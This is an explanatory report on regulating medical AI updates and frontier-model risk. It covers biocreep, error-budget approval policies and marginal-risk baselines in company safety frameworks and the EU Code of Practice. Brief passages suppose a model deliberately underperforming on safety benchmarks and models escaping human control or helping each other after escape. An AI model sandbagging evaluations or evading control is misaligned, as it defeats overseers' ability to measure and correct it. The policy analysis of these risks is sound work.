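Hardware could also explain part of the association. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. They had also recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software sold alone, a difference Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for.

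The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other factors. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the ranges around these figures overlap almost entirely. The analysis may understate the value of studies because it also adjusted for problems reported after sale. If poor testing causes those problems, the adjustment removes part of the effect the analysis was meant to measure.

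The two studies used largely the same devices, so neither independently confirms the other. They give a regulator reason to watch untested devices closely, especially in the first year or two. A stronger reason to require a test is that, without one, nobody knows how well the device works.

### Conditions to attach

Conditional approval makes most sense when only real use can provide the missing evidence and mistakes are reversible. For example, the triage AI might have passed tests on stored records while its effect on waiting times is still unknown. The regulator could allow a monitored rollout in a few hospitals that continue to use the comparator for a random share of patients. This rollout would also serve as the confirmatory trial, and the hospitals could return to the comparator if the AI failed.

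A stopping rule specifies the results that end the rollout. For the dosing AI, suppose the regulator accepts one overdose per 10,000 patients and the next stage covers 20,000. Stopping at the first overdose would have an 86% chance of halting an AI that just meets this standard. Stopping at the sixth would have less than a 2% chance of halting that AI, but a 93% chance of halting one with five times the accepted rate. The regulator might choose a lower number if overdoses are often fatal. Whatever the number, the pause should be automatic, because a committee that has to debate each overdose will be under pressure to wait for another.

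Hospitals should report incidents and near misses to the regulator as well as to the developer, along with the number of patients treated, so that the regulator can calculate rates. Reports contain useful warnings. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no reports in the American database or the European safety notices that the researchers searched. A regulator that relies only on reports will miss many faults, so the developer should also have to check a random sample of cases regularly.

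An expiry date puts the burden of proof back on the developer, who has to act to keep the approval. Under accelerated approval, the FDA has to act to remove a drug whose trial is late. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse without confirmatory data, and co-author Tinglong Dai repeated the proposal in Optometry Times (2025).

The approval's expiry date should depend on how long the evidence takes to collect. If the participating hospitals see 200 patients with the disease each month, a trial with two groups of 2,100 takes 21 months, so an approval of about two and a half years leaves time for analysis. If the developer falls behind, the regulator can stop sales to new hospitals well before the deadline, which is easier than taking the product away from hospitals that rely on it. Those hospitals also need a plan for working without it, or the regulator will find it very hard to let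 the approval lapse.

The approval should also name the exact version it covers. A developer may replace its model several times in two and a half years, so the confirmatory trial could end with good evidence about a version that nobody uses anymore.

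## Approving later versions without gradual decline

Developers keep changing their software, so a regulator that approves one exact version also needs a procedure for the next. A new version may fix a fault, work with new scanners or cost less to run, and repeating the whole trial for every change would delay good updates for years. Testing each new version for noninferiority against the one in use is quicker, but a version can pass while being slightly worse than the one before. Without further limits, these small losses can add up over successive versions, a problem known as biocreep.

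### Ten updates with a 2-point margin

The approved tool from the earlier examples finds 90% of patients with a disease, and past trials support a gain of at least 6 percentage points over unaided clinicians. Suppose the regulator sets a margin of 2 points for updates. The table shows how far the detection rate could fall, depending on which version the developer has to test against.

| Updates approved | Each tested against the version before it | Each tested against the first approved version |
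|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 84% | 88% |
| 5 | 80% | 88% |
| 10 | 70% | 88% |

If the developer compares each new version only with the last approved one, a permitted loss of 2 points per update can add up. Three updates can erase the tool's whole proven advantage over clinicians, and ten can lower its performance by 20 points. The developer can instead compare every later version with a fixed earlier one, called the reference version. The total permitted loss then stays at 2 points, however many updates follow.

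Few developers would lose almost 2 points with every update, but smaller losses pass more easily. In a test that gives an equally good update a 90% chance of passing, an update that is 1 point worse still has a 37% chance. A developer that proposed one of these worse updates every month, without cheating, would get about four a year approved even if every test worked as designed. After a year, the tool would find about 4 fewer patients in every 100.

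Harm limits compound in the same way. If regulators allow each version to cause up to 10% more overdoses than the last, the tenth update could cause 2.6 times as many as the original.

A regulator has to protect later improvements as well as the starting level, but a fixed reference version protects only the starting level. If the fifth update raises the detection rate to 96%, the sixth can drop to 88% and still pass, because an update passes if it is no more than 2 points below the original.

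### How often biocreep happens with drugs

Drug trials provide decades of evidence on this problem, and it is mixed. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) describes a near miss with antifungal drugs, which doctors give to feverish patients with weakened immune systems in case they have a fungal infection. Regulators approved the first drug in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. In a noninferiority trial, a newer form of the drug and the original each had a 49% success rate.

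A third drug, voriconazole, then succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the newer form. This trial defined fever differently, which changed the success rates. The confidence interval for the shortfall ran from 0.1 to 12 points, so voriconazole was probably worse, but it would still have passed with a 15-point margin. The FDA's advisers found the evidence inadequate in 2001. If the agency had approved voriconazole on a lenient margin, the maker of a fourth drug could have tested it against voriconazole with the same margin.

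Fleming thinks biocreep has already happened with antibiotics for ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of bronchitis. After generations of noninferiority trials, the FDA had approved more than a dozen drugs for each condition, and some may not help patients at all.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence of biocreep among new drugs submitted from 2002 to 2009, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010). GAO's report, *New Drug Approval* (2010), lists 18 drugs that the FDA approved on noninferiority evidence. FDA officials told GAO that the comparator from one trial would most likely be used again in the next unless the newer drug had proved superior, which is much like keeping a fixed reference version. But GAO also notes that without placebo groups nobody can measure whether biocreep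 has occurred, so this finding is only mildly reassuring.

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments did better than the old ones on average. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, found more cause for concern when they estimated how well the margins in 174 trials would screen out worse treatments. In the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being worse than the old one. That estimate assumes that 69% of new treatments are worse to begin with, a proportion nobody has measured. And a slightly worse treatment causes biocreep only if it becomes the comparator in a later trial.

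*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) provides the most detailed evidence, from a simulation. Each simulated chain of trials began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug, followed by ten noninferiority trials in which each new drug had to keep half of its comparator's effect. In most simulations, the comparator was the approved drug with the largest estimated effect. The researchers ran 1,000 chains for each set of assumptions.

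Biocreep was rare as long as each drug worked equally well in every trial. In one typical setting, 0.6% of the chains led to approval of a drug with little or no effect, and the worst setting reached 6%. The results were worse when the constancy assumption failed. When the share of patients who respond to this type of drug was set to fall from 95% to 45% over the chain, up to 16.3% of chains led to approval of an ineffective drug. Making the trials five times as informative only reduced this to 10.2%. The chains that led to these approvals also tended to start with an inflated estimate of the first drug's effect, so a regulator should measure a reference version especially carefully.

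In the simulations described so far, a new drug's strength did not depend on its comparator's. When the researchers instead made each new drug slightly weaker, on average, than its comparator, the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug rose from zero to 23% in one setting. This result is more worrying for software because updates are closer to this case: developers usually build them from the version in use.

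Devices may also be more exposed than drugs to gradual decline. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found several that compared stents or heart valves from different manufacturers, often with margins that allowed over 50% more bad outcomes. It warns that this decline, known as biocreep, could occur if companies test each generation only against the one before. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on placebo-controlled trials of the original comparator, which would tie every later drug to the same starting point.

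### A simulation of updates to medical AI

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines what would happen if software updates went on sale automatically after passing a statistical test. Its hypothetical program decides whether a patient has a disease, and is judged on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears.

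The developer can propose any change, including a harmful one. It might retrain the program, add a new kind of patient data or simplify the model to save money. The approval policy treats each proposal as a new program, and approval is based only on its results. An update is acceptable if it loses no more than 5 points on either outcome and improves at least one. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times.

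In the first simulation, each proposed update loses 2.5 points on one outcome and gains 1.25 on the other, and the outcome that gets worse alternates from one update to the next. After two updates the program is 1.25 points worse on both outcomes, and after 20 it would be 12.5 points worse on each, even though every update looks like a tolerable trade.

The researchers compared four ways of testing updates:

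- **Reset** tests each update against the version in use, with a 5% error rate.
- **Baseline** tests each update against the first approved version, also with a 5% error rate.
- **Fixed budget** tests each update against every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period.
- **Earned budget** runs the same tests, but allows more risk after the developer proves a real improvement.

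The table compares their sensitivity with that of a policy of allowing no updates. The results for specificity are almost identical.

| Policy | Steady decline: sensitivity at the end | Rise and fall: sensitivity at the end | Rapid improvement: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Fixed budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
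| Earned budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the steady-decline case, the reset policy approved about nine updates per run, and the program lost about 7 points on each outcome. Under the baseline policy, the program lost only about 1 point, because the accumulated losses soon became too large for further updates to pass a test against the first version.

The baseline policy failed in the second simulation, where the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. Once the program had improved well beyond its first version, almost any update could pass. The policy approved about 42 updates per run, and average sensitivity was 76.6%, hardly better than the 76.2% from approving everything. The reset policy did best because a clearly worse update couldn't beat the good version already in use.

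So each simple policy is safe for only one of the two patterns of updates, and a regulator can't know in advance which pattern a developer will produce. The two budget policies worked in both simulations because they compare each update with every version approved so far. Comparing it with the oldest version guards against slow decline, and comparing it with newer ones protects recent gains.

### How an error budget works

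Repeated testing gives a bad update many chances to pass by luck. With a 5% error rate, the chance of approving at least one of 15 unacceptable updates is 54%. An error budget limits the total risk across all of these tests.

Feng and colleagues define a bad approval as one where the update is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. In their simulations, the fixed budget allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds, or one in about 75 rounds. The policy then works as follows:

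1. The developer proposes an update, and the policy spends part of the budget on it. An even split gives each update an error rate of roughly 1.3%.
2. The update faces the oldest approved version first. It moves on to the next version only if it passes, and it stops at the first failure.
3. If there isn't enough data yet, the developer can wait and test again as more patients arrive, usually for up to five rounds. The 1.3% covers all of these attempts.
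4. Once the tests are more than 15 rounds old, their share returns to the budget.

Because an update must pass every comparison, adding older versions doesn't raise the risk of a bad approval, and the policy needn't divide the 1.3% among them. The fourth step restores the risk allowance that earlier updates used. Without it, the allowed error rate for each new update would shrink toward zero, and eventually even a much better version could hardly pass.

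The earned budget rewards proven progress. The policy names an approved version as a benchmark if it proves superior to the previous benchmark. The spending limit is then:

risk spent in 15 rounds ≤ 0.2 × (1 + number of new benchmarks)

One new benchmark raises the limit to 0.4, and two raise it to 0.6. A separate budget limits how often the policy names a false benchmark. The researchers gave no reward for ordinary approvals, because a developer could otherwise alternate between two nearly equal versions and collect a reward each time.

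Neither budget policy made a bad approval in the 50 runs of steady decline. By the rule of three, that result alone is still compatible with bad approvals in about 6% of runs. But the researchers prove mathematically that the policies stay within their error limits, as long as the patients and the source of the data don't change.

This protection delays good updates. In the rapid-improvement simulation, every proposal was 4 points better on both outcomes than the version in use. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 80% sensitivity, but the fixed budget reached that level later. Its sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run, compared with 77.1% for the reset policy and 79.0% for approving everything.

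The delay did more harm in another simulation, where the first version detected only 57% of sick patients and the developer kept retraining it on more data. Average sensitivity was 82.5% with the fixed budget and 92.2% with no testing. A regulator should therefore be slower to approve a poor first version if it plans to be strict about updates.

### When conditions change

The budgets failed when changing conditions altered which version was better. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were each worse on average than the version in use, while performance rose and fell over time. When the update was worse at every moment, the fixed budget approved about one update in 50 runs. When the update was sometimes better, the budget approved about 41. Average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the first version.

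If a developer retrained a chest X-ray program on winter patients, many of them with pneumonia, the new version might beat the old one all winter and then do worse for the rest of the year. Testing both versions on a full year of patients would reveal this, but the developer would have to wait for the data.

The simulations also assume that the correct diagnosis is available soon after each patient is tested. Feng and colleagues describe a cancer blood test whose results researchers compare with diagnoses made over the next 30 months. A developer that updated such a test every month would release about 30 new versions before researchers could finish evaluating the first.

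### Requiring a gain instead of permitting a loss

A regulator or developer can also require every update to improve the system by a minimum amount. This rule is useful for AI systems that repeatedly edit themselves and would otherwise keep any edit that scores higher on a test.

Unless edits must beat the current version by a minimum margin, some useless ones will pass by chance. If 80 of 100 proposed edits have no effect, about 40 of those will score higher than the current version on a noisy test. Slightly harmful edits will sometimes score higher too, and later versions will then build on them.

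This minimum gain is also a margin, but it is the opposite of a noninferiority margin:

- Permitted loss: the new version may be up to 2 points worse.
- Required gain: the new version must be at least 2 points better.

Ten approvals under the first rule can lose 20 points if each version is compared only with the one approved before it. Ten under the second should gain 20, apart from testing errors. Requiring a gain is a good default for software that edits itself many times a day, since rejecting a useless edit does little harm. It is a bad blanket rule for medical updates, because it would block a security fix that leaves accuracy unchanged. For medical updates, the regulator needs to set a permitted loss and a reference version to measure it against.

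### Chains of AI devices

The US 510(k) route has no fixed reference version, because each cleared device can become the predicate for the next. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, notes that this "daisy-chaining" can quickly make it hard to tell how a device's equivalence was established.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) traced the predicates of AI devices from 2024. The FDA authorized 168 such devices that year, 159 of them through the 510(k) route, and 155 had an identifiable main predicate. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain of ten devices would take about 22 years to form, so biocreep through predicates would be slower than biocreep through monthly updates.

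The 155 devices relied on 141 predicates, only 14 of which served more than one device. The study didn't count other years, when some predicates may have served other devices. Even so, competing programs are not all measured against the same reference version. About a third of the predicates weren't AI devices.

This doesn't show that AI devices are getting worse. A new device can be much better than its predicate, and the law requires it to be at least as safe and effective. But outsiders can rarely check whether it is, because the public summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity for only 29% of the devices. 510(k) clearance also doesn't require prospective testing in people, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a decline could go unnoticed.

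### Plans for changes approved in advance

In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new application. Almarie and colleagues found such plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%).

The tests written into a plan determine whether it sets a fixed reference version. The FDA outlined the idea of such plans in a 2019 discussion paper but didn't specify how the tests should work, so Feng and colleagues set out to do that.

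The choice of which version the plan compares updates with can make a large difference. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% when its maker tested it for the FDA. If a plan let each update fall up to 2 percentage points below "the current version", sensitivity could drop to 67% after ten updates. If the plan used "the version the FDA cleared" instead, sensitivity could not go below 85%.

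Naming the cleared version as the comparator is also safer than writing a fixed sensitivity of 85% into the plan. If sharper scanners raise the cleared version's sensitivity from 85% to 93%, an update with 85% sensitivity would meet the fixed threshold despite being 8 points worse on the same scans. Developers can store the cleared version and run it on current patients' scans to measure its performance instead of assuming it hasn't changed.

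US law prevents one kind of drift. Under the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, a company can use only the version that the FDA cleared or approved as a predicate, not a version later changed under one of these plans. Losses from unreviewed updates therefore can't lower the standard for the next device. But the rule doesn't limit how far the updated product itself can decline, and every new clearance creates another possible predicate.

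### A rule for updates, and what it costs

A regulator of high-risk AI could combine the best parts of these approaches:

- The developer keeps a working copy of the first approved version. Every update has to be noninferior to it on new cases, and within the harm limits.
- If an update proves superior on one main outcome and no worse on the others, it becomes a second reference version. Later updates have to be noninferior to both, and a still better version can replace the second but never the first.
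- All updates in a year share one error budget, including updates that fail.
- Every two years or so, the regulator reviews the product in full and compares it again with whatever patients would otherwise get.

Comparing each update with the second reference version protects improvements, and also comparing it with the first limits the damage if the regulator wrongly concludes that an earlier update was superior. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which experts do a thorough analysis every couple of years and an automatic policy handles the updates in between. The thorough analysis is needed because comparisons with earlier versions don't show whether clinicians or rival products have improved.

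The main difficulty is collecting enough data. Suppose both versions read the same scans and give different results for 8% of patients with the disease. With a 2-point margin and the usual 2.5% error rate, a developer needs about 2,100 patients with the disease to give an equally good update a 90% chance of passing a comparison with one reference version. The table shows what happens when several updates share that 2.5%.

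| Updates a year | Error rate for each | Patients with the disease per update | Patients with the disease per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 0.625% | 2,860 | 11,400 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 3,340 | 33,400 |

These figures assume new patients for each test, because a developer that reuses the same scans will gradually fit its software to them. Two versions of one program may disagree less often than two rival products. If the versions disagree on 4% of patients instead of 8%, the developer needs half as many patients for the test.

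Most developers would respond by releasing fewer, larger updates, and patients would wait longer for improvements. The rule would also be hard on small companies, which have access to fewer patients. A regulator could help by collecting new cases from many hospitals and testing several companies' updates on them.

Some updates are too urgent to wait for a test on thousands of cases. If a fault is hurting patients or attackers can get into the software, the developer should release the fix at once, run the test afterwards and withdraw the fix if it fails. The regulator should limit this exception to changes that only repair the fault, or developers will start to describe ordinary updates as urgent.

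## Measuring a frontier model's risk against other models

A company that tests each update against a fixed reference version controls both models being compared. Developers of frontier models often compare more loosely, testing a new model against whatever AI models people can already use, including those of rival companies. They call the result marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline.

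Marginal risk is the risk a model adds, and absolute risk is the total. Suppose a new model would raise the yearly chance of a major attack on a power grid from 3% to 4%. Its marginal risk is one percentage point, and the absolute risk is 4%. A regulator could tolerate a one-point increase and still find 4% far too high.

### One model, four baselines

Calculating a marginal risk requires choosing a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe several in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI, with the AI available at a fixed past date, with its own previous model or with a competitor's model.

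Suppose researchers measure how often amateurs break into a copy of a hospital's network. With the new model's help, 55 of every 1,000 attempts succeed. The harm limit allows 10 more successes per 1,000 than the baseline. We assume these figures are exact.

| Baseline | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Change with the new model | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 10 | +45 | No |
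| Best models of 2023 | 15 | +40 | No |
| Developer's last model | 48 | +7 | Yes |
| Competitor's current model | 60 | −5 | Yes |

The new model far exceeds the limit when compared with the two older baselines, but it looks like a safety improvement beside the competitor's model. Both results are correct. If attackers can already use the competitor's model, releasing this one may change little. But a government that wants to know how much AI has endangered hospitals needs the comparison with a baseline that has no AI.

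*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which type they use, so a company's claim of low marginal risk could be relative to almost any baseline in the table.

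They also warn that under post-AI baselines, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose three companies take turns releasing models, and each new model allows 9 more successes per 1,000 than the most dangerous one on the market. Every model stays within the limit of 10, but after six releases, successes per 1,000 have risen from 60 to 114. If each company releases two models a year, this takes one year.

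### The case for relative baselines

Absolute risk would be a better basis for decisions if anyone could measure it well. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence for calculating their probability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, discusses this problem in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from the past failure rates of components, whereas risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from experts' judgment.

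Comparing two models avoids part of the difficulty of predicting total harm. Nobody knows how many amateurs will attack real hospitals next year, so the number of break-ins could be 5 or 5,000. Researchers can still find that each attempt is 8% less likely to succeed with the new model than with the competitor's. The unknown number of attempts cancels out, provided that the new model doesn't lead more people to try.

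*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI that replaces an existing process. It proposes assessing the difference between the old and new systems without the correct answers needed to score both, because those answers may be expensive, incomplete or years away.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate marginal risk for misuse. Analysts break an attack into steps and use historical rates, past incidents and expert advice to estimate each step as if attackers had no AI language models. They then estimate how much the models change each step. This works less well for loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct or shut down an AI, because that risk has no baseline without AI. The marginal risk is then the whole risk, so analysts again face the difficulty of measuring absolute risk.

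A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a developer keeping to a 2023 standard could fall behind less careful rivals, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if hospitals have replaced most of their old software since 2023, a test on the old networks would overstate today's danger.

Comparisons with other models matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that such a model adds minimal risk if it only offers abilities that people can already get cheaply and easily elsewhere. It also reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with these alternatives. A developer that claims its model adds little risk may therefore never have measured the added risk.

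### What the companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, which are policies for the most severe risks, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a clause could let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

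The table gives the current clauses for Anthropic and OpenAI. For the other four companies, it gives the clauses that Williams and colleagues quoted in October 2025.

| Company | Date of framework | How other models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Comparison with rivals can help justify going ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
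| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Top risk level applies only if a threat would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

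Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the brief appeared. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. By May 2025 Anthropic had added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

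The new policy also requires more disclosure. In its regular risk reports, Anthropic must assess absolute risk and acknowledge when it is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic defends a decision partly by comparing its model with others, it must explain what it knows about rivals' abilities and safeguards and how that affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report.

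Conversely, Anthropic commits to matching its competitors' overall level of protection or delaying its own models if all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy also sometimes uses an older baseline. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model replaces scarce experts whom a team would need, for example, in a world with only the best AI of 2023.

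These disclosure rules are better than those in the old clause, but the commitment on absolute risk is weaker. The policy also gives no figure for how much marginal risk would be too much.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is older, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes the conditions under which OpenAI may relax its safeguards. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. If every company followed this rule, each would have to stay more protective than the least careful company, but that company would still determine how far the others could relax their safeguards.

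If Meta's definition is read literally and two models could each enable the same attack, neither would reach the top risk level, because the attack would still be possible with the other model. Either one would reach that level if the other didn't exist. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

The clauses also set no limits on harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

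### What a company would have to establish

The companies argue that once a rival has released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, so stricter safeguards on another model would barely reduce the total risk. Safeguards also take time and money, although none of the frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined explicitly listed competition as a reason for relaxing them.

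To rely on this argument, a company has to establish three things:

1. The rival's model has crossed the same danger threshold.
2. Its safeguards are weaker.
3. Relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies struggle to establish the first point even for their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company judging a rival's model may have to rely on announcements that exaggerate the model's performance or on tests that aren't comparable with the company's own.

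Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and different methods can work equally well. A drug company with the same problem would be proposing a comparator whose effect is unknown, and the FDA would be unlikely to accept a noninferiority margin based on it.

Even perfect information about the rival's model would leave the total risk uncertain. Releasing the new model leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. GovAI's researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, an attacker might plan with one model and write code with another.

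Accidents increase with the number of users. Suppose a small company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice in 10 of every million conversations, and a popular one does so in 1 of every million. If the small company's chatbot has 10 million conversations a week, it gives dangerous advice 100 times. If the popular one has 50 million, it does so 50 times. If the popular chatbot's owner relaxed its safeguards to the small company's level, the chatbot would be no worse than its rival per conversation, but it would give dangerous advice 500 times a week, and the total for both would rise from 150 to 600.

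The argument is even weaker for loss of control. If each model independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2% with two models and almost 10% with ten. The chance would be lower if the models shared a flaw, because they would tend to fail together. It could be higher if escaped models helped each other.

The brief compares companies that excuse themselves in this way with asbestos mines. Suppose a man works in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause his cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the man would have got cancer anyway, but some courts would hold every owner liable. The brief also says that an aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. These clauses can become looser as more dangerous models enter service, unlike GAMAB,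 the railway rule of "overall at least as good", which becomes stricter as safer systems are introduced.

### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" test

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to a noninferiority rule. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*.

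The model used for comparison must be a "safe reference model". Either it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In both cases, there must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The exception for earlier models resembles the US rule that lets medical devices sold before May 1976 serve as predicates.

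A developer must also know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes if the developer made that model. To use a competitor's model, the developer needs all the information necessary for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). This requirement excludes most competitors' models and avoids much of the guesswork that GovAI criticizes.

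A new model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light-weight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

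The Code sets no numerical margin, and "margin of error" is an unfortunate term. Unlike a noninferiority margin, a margin of error measures uncertainty, which grows as the test gets smaller.

Suppose two models each correctly answer about half of 100 different questions on hacking. The 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 14 percentage points. If a developer treated any difference within that range as negligible, a new model that was really 10 points better at hacking would have about a 70% chance of passing. Smaller tests have wider margins of error, so the developer would have a reason to keep its tests small.

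Other parts of the Code count against this reading. Fourteen points is hardly negligible, and developers must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". A better rule would set a limit in advance, such as 2 points, and require the upper end of the interval for the increase to fall below it. If both models answered the same questions and differed on a tenth of them, a developer would need about 2,600 questions to give an equally capable model a 90% chance of passing.

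The condition about known differences has a similar weakness. A developer that investigates less will know of fewer differences, which can help its model pass. Low scores also help, so the developer would benefit if the testing were poor or the model deliberately underperformed.

If a model passes the test for a particular risk, the developer doesn't have to have independent outsiders test the model for that risk before release, or give them free access for such testing afterwards. If it passes for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its risk report every six months. The standard for release stays the same, so the developer must still conclude that the model's risks are acceptable in absolute terms.

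This makes sense for a family of related models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer has shown that Opus is safe, it can apply similar safeguards to Sonnet and rely on the earlier work. Repeating every external test for a less capable model in the same family would probably add little.

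The text leaves open whether a model approved by comparison can later serve as a reference itself. Suppose model B passes by comparison with model A, and the developer then wants to compare model C with B. A new reference must have completed the full risk assessment, but B skipped the outside tests. On a strict reading, B doesn't qualify, so C must be compared with A. A looser reading would allow B to serve as the reference because it completed every step that applied to it. The AI Office could resolve this by stating that a model approved by comparison can't become a reference until it completes the steps it skipped.

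If model A later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference for model B or complete the skipped steps. The Code doesn't specify what happens to model C if B was its reference.

The European Commission's Code uses competitors' models as a baseline in one exemption. Developers normally have to protect a model against theft, but not if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model. As open-weight models improve, however, the exemption will cover increasingly dangerous models, even if the open ones should never have been released.

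### How risk creep differs from biocreep

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for the danger that many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, add up to a large one. It happens the same way as biocreep, through a moving comparator and a small accepted loss at each step.

With drugs, part of the decline occurs because a slightly worse drug sometimes does well in its trial by chance. Frontier developers, by contrast, deliberately make each model more capable, and many dangerous abilities improve along with the useful ones. Each new comparator therefore tends to be more dangerous than the last, even if every test is accurate.

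A patient who takes a new drug usually stops taking the old one, so a poor drug harms only the patients who take it. But AI models remain available side by side, so an attacker can choose the most dangerous one or combine several, and the victims can be people who never used any of them. An AI company that relaxes its safeguards can also give its rivals a reason to do the same, whereas selling a drug doesn't make a rival's drug more harmful.

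A company's marginal risk can shrink as the total risk grows. Suppose each of three companies independently has a 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes it is 87.5%, and with only two companies it would be 75%. Each company can therefore say that it adds only 12.5 percentage points, a quarter of the risk it would pose alone.

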